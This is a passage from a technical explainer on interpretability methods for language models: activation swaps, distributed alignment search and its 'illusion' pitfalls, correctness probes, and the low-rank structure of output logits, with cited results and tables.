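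The researchers changed the model's internal representation of this bit at the token where the model had written it, without changing the text. The model then applied the next move to the changed bit in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another. Edits of the same rank in other subspaces had this effect in about 2 percent of cases. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had given the model a state to work with rather than a fixed answer.

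In the first version of the task, they then steered the model with a function vector, an average of attention outputs from prompts that demonstrate the task. This produced the target state in 64 percent of held-out cases. The median cosine between this edit and the edit to the bit was only 0.25, and 6 to 13 percent of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace used to edit the bit. Quite different changes to an activation can thus lead to the same answer, though the experiment does not rule out that later layers convert one change into the other.

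The steering vectors in the paper's tests on verb tense and translation were also 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference at that point between activations on prompts that demonstrated the task and prompts that didn't. Scaled down to that natural size, they had less than 2 percent of the reference effect. The null-space argument assumes small changes, so it may not describe steering at the strengths that work.

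Editing the hidden bit with full effect required one dimension in the first version of the task and two in the second, although the variable is binary in both. A single difference of means gives only one direction, so the researchers could detect the second dimension only because they computed a separate difference for each value of the rest of the state.

### Learning which subspace to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), one of the methods that produced the sentiment directions, can search for subspaces of any size. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher starts with a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes, such as whether two symbols are equal, and proceeds as follows:

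1. Run the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and record their activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the same place.
2. Choose $k$ orthogonal unit vectors as the columns of a matrix $R$. Replace the base's components along them with those of the source:

$$h'=h_b+RR^\top(h_s-h_b).$$

3. Let the model continue from $h'$, and compare its output with the one the hypothesis predicts when the variable takes its value from the source.
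4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent until the outputs match the predictions as often as possible, then test it on new pairs of inputs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how closely the outputs after a swap match the predicted ones. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score means that every intervention has the same effect in the model and in the hypothesized algorithm.

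*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) finds the size of the subspace, $k$, by repeating the training with different values and keeping the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns the size together with the directions. Everything that does not affect the output belongs to a leftover subspace, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls the behavioral null-space.

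A swap can succeed even when the subspace doesn't contain exactly the variable in the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for two relations, equality between symbols and entailment between words. But the entailment subspace, unlike the equality subspace, broke down into parts that represented the identities of the words.

DAS also measures only the dimensions that later layers read for the tested output, so it can find one dimension for a concept that occupies two. In the earlier two-context example, the model represents a concept on the first axis in context A and on the second in context B. If we replace the component along (1, 1) of a positive case in context A, (1, 0), with that of a negative case, (−1, 0), we get (0, −1). If later layers read the sum of the coordinates, they get −1, as intended, and one dimension is enough. If they read only the first axis in context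 A and only the second in context B, they get 0, and no single dimension works in both contexts.

### How many dimensions correctness needs

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used DAS to investigate how many dimensions represent the correctness of an answer. They ran 11 models (124 million to 14 billion parameters) on correct and incorrect answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions and recorded the activation at the last token. Linear probes separated the two kinds of answer with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97.

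Cho and colleagues argue that neither steering nor erasure bounds the dimension. Successful steering shows that one direction influences the output, but others may do so too. Erasure lowered the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in the five models tested, but one projection is always enough to erase a binary label linearly, as LEACE showed. With iterative removal, however, AUROCs were still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds. They conclude that of their three methods only DAS can bound the dimension, because it varies the size of the subspace directly.

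| Model | AUROC, 1 dimension | Best AUROC (dimensions) | AUROC, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |

The scores peak at one to five dimensions, which Cho and colleagues take as the upper limit on the dimension of the causal effect in these models. But using one dimension gives a score within 0.011 of the best in every model, so the peaks are weak evidence that correctness needs more than one.

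A more serious problem is that this version of DAS did not involve the models' outputs. Cho and colleagues ran it on stored activations and counted a swap as successful if it flipped the prediction of a classifier trained on the correctness labels. A linear classifier depends only on a single weighted sum of the activation, so exchanging the component along its weights always exchanges its predictions, whatever the model does with the activation. If their classifier was linear, the low dimension follows from the binary label, and even if it was nonlinear, the sweep would describe the classifier, not the model. Their argument that DAS can bound the dimension holds for swaps that change the model's own output, but this experiment didn't make such swaps.

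Partial least squares gives a second count, which has a similar limitation. It finds the direction that has the greatest covariance with the labels, then adds directions that improve the prediction. Probes restricted to these directions did best with two to eight of them. In Qwen2-7B, for example, AUROC rose from 0.828 with one direction to 0.896 with five, then fell to 0.843 with 32.

A partial least squares probe can need two directions for a concept that moves the activation along only one. In the earlier example of honesty and politeness, the activation is $(z, z+f)$, and changing honesty moves it along (1, 1). The first direction the probe finds is therefore (1, 1), which gives $2z+f$, a mix of honesty and politeness. Adding a second direction lets the probe recover $z$ exactly. The extra directions may therefore remove noise rather than represent further aspects of correctness. The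 number of directions also varied with the data. A simpler version of the test on Qwen2-7B gave peaks at 2, 3, 5 and 12 directions for four sets of questions, with TruthfulQA now at 12.

Counting dimensions within one dataset also misses directions that only appear in others. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated answers, while probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher. The absolute cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.08. On three more similar datasets, the TruthfulQA probes averaged between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models, so the datasets share part of their correctness signal.

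### Steering with orthogonal directions alone

Cho and colleagues made a comparison that the tests on five traits lacked. They steered six models with the correctness direction, with a random direction, and with the same random direction after removing its component along the correctness direction. The table shows how many percentage points lower the error rate on 617 held-out questions was under the strongest push toward correct answers than under the strongest push toward incorrect ones.

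| Model | Learned | Random | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

In five of the six models, the learned direction clearly had the larger effect, so it isn't interchangeable with an arbitrary orthogonal one. In Gemma, the orthogonal direction changed the error rate more than the learned one did, and with the opposite sign. The two controls are almost identical vectors, so the differences between their effects, up to 1.4 points, give a rough idea of the noise.

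These effects are modest, and they depend on a crude measure that scores an answer as correct if it shares more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. Because the experiment used only random controls, it also does not rule out that other directions would work as well as the learned one.

### Swaps that activate a dormant direction

A successful swap can create a route to the output that the model was not using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with two directions. The activations for the two inputs differ along the first, called disconnected, but it does not affect later layers. The second, called dormant, could change the output but has the same value for both inputs.

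Let the first coordinate be disconnected and the second dormant, with a source activation of (1, 0) and a base activation of (−1, 0). Swapping the component along (1, 1) gives

$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1).$$

The dormant coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the swap had transferred the concept. Replacing the base's whole activation with the source's would have had no effect, because the two differ only in a coordinate that later layers ignore. Therefore, if swapping one component changes the output more than swapping the whole activation does, that is a warning sign.

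The example also shows that a researcher can add null-space components freely to a vector used for steering, but not to one used for swaps or ablation. Steering adds a fixed vector, so the disconnected part of (1, 1) has no effect. In a swap, the same part determines how far the activation moves along the dormant direction. Directional ablation has the same problem, because removing the component along (1, 1) turns (−1, 0) into (−½, ½). Using the same vector for steering and ablation, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, therefore narrows the choice of vectors more than steering alone does.

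Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a task where a model completes sentences like "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". Using DAS, they found a direction in the hidden activations of one layer's feed-forward block that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had shown that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. The matrix that maps a block's hidden activations back to the residual stream has a large null space, so many directions in those activations are disconnected.

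DAS can also find directions that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues found one in the residual stream for the same task and confirmed its role with further experiments on the components that write to it and read from it. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. Most of the concept directions discussed so far come from the residual stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated DAS. Their objection is a reason not to reject a subspace merely because part of it is disconnected. But the arithmetic of the example still holds, so even when a swap succeeds, researchers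 still need to check whether the model normally uses the subspace.

### Flexible maps and untrained models

DAS looks for a variable in a linear subspace. A more flexible method could apply a nonlinear transformation to the activation, swap some of the transformed coordinates and then reverse the transformation. This would also find variables that the model represents nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if there is no limit on the transformation.

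One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so a flexible enough transformation can compute the algorithm's variable from the activation, whether or not the network does. The transformation can carry out a swap by returning an activation that leads to the required output.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the task of completing sentences with a name. Nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. The maps also succeeded on the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. The maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so a map's complexity gives some information about the model even when the score does not.

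The problem does not arise with linear maps, which is an argument for standard DAS. But standard DAS assumes that the model represents the variable linearly, so a DAS result is not independent evidence for that assumption. Likewise, a low dimension found with DAS means that a small linear subspace is enough for the swap. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the score depends on training.

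### Low rank in the outputs

The outputs used to judge an intervention also have limited dimension. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built matrices with one row for each of up to 10,000 text fragments. Each row contains the model's next-token logits after various continuations of that fragment. These matrices have low approximate rank, and the same linear relations between rows mostly hold when the continuations are random sequences of tokens.

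This is not simply a result of the final layer, which restricts the logits for a single next token to as many dimensions as the activation has. It is also not a property of the architecture alone. The singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each successive dimension, fall approximately as a power law:

$$\sigma_i\approx C\,i^{-a}.$$

The exponent $a$ was about 0.54 for OLMo-7B and 0.37 for an untrained OLMo-1B. The squared singular values have a finite sum only when $a$ exceeds ½. In that case, a fixed number of dimensions can approximate the matrix to a given accuracy, however large the matrix becomes.

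That number need not be small. If the power law with an exponent of 0.536 held exactly for a matrix with 10,000 rows, the first 100 dimensions would contain only about 60 percent of its squared length. Low rank here means that the matrix needs far fewer dimensions than an arbitrary matrix of that size would.

One can infer from this work that output-based tests may detect only a few of the dimensions in which two interventions differ. If steered outputs stay within the same low-dimensional structure, two edits that differ in thousands of activation dimensions could have nearly the same effect on every prompt. The inference is uncertain because the work did not test interventions. Its matrices come from unsteered models, and steering vectors many times larger than natural changes could push the outputs outside this structure.

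Most steering experiments use an even narrower measure, such as the average score for one trait. For small edits, the change in that score is approximately $\alpha\,g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the average gradient of the score. In a model with 4,096 activation dimensions, measuring this change constrains one dimension of $v$ and leaves 4,095 free, just as one column of labels limits a fitted readout to rank one. Many vectors will therefore produce the same change in score in any model. Comparing the full output probabilities over many prompts and continuations would distinguish more of them.
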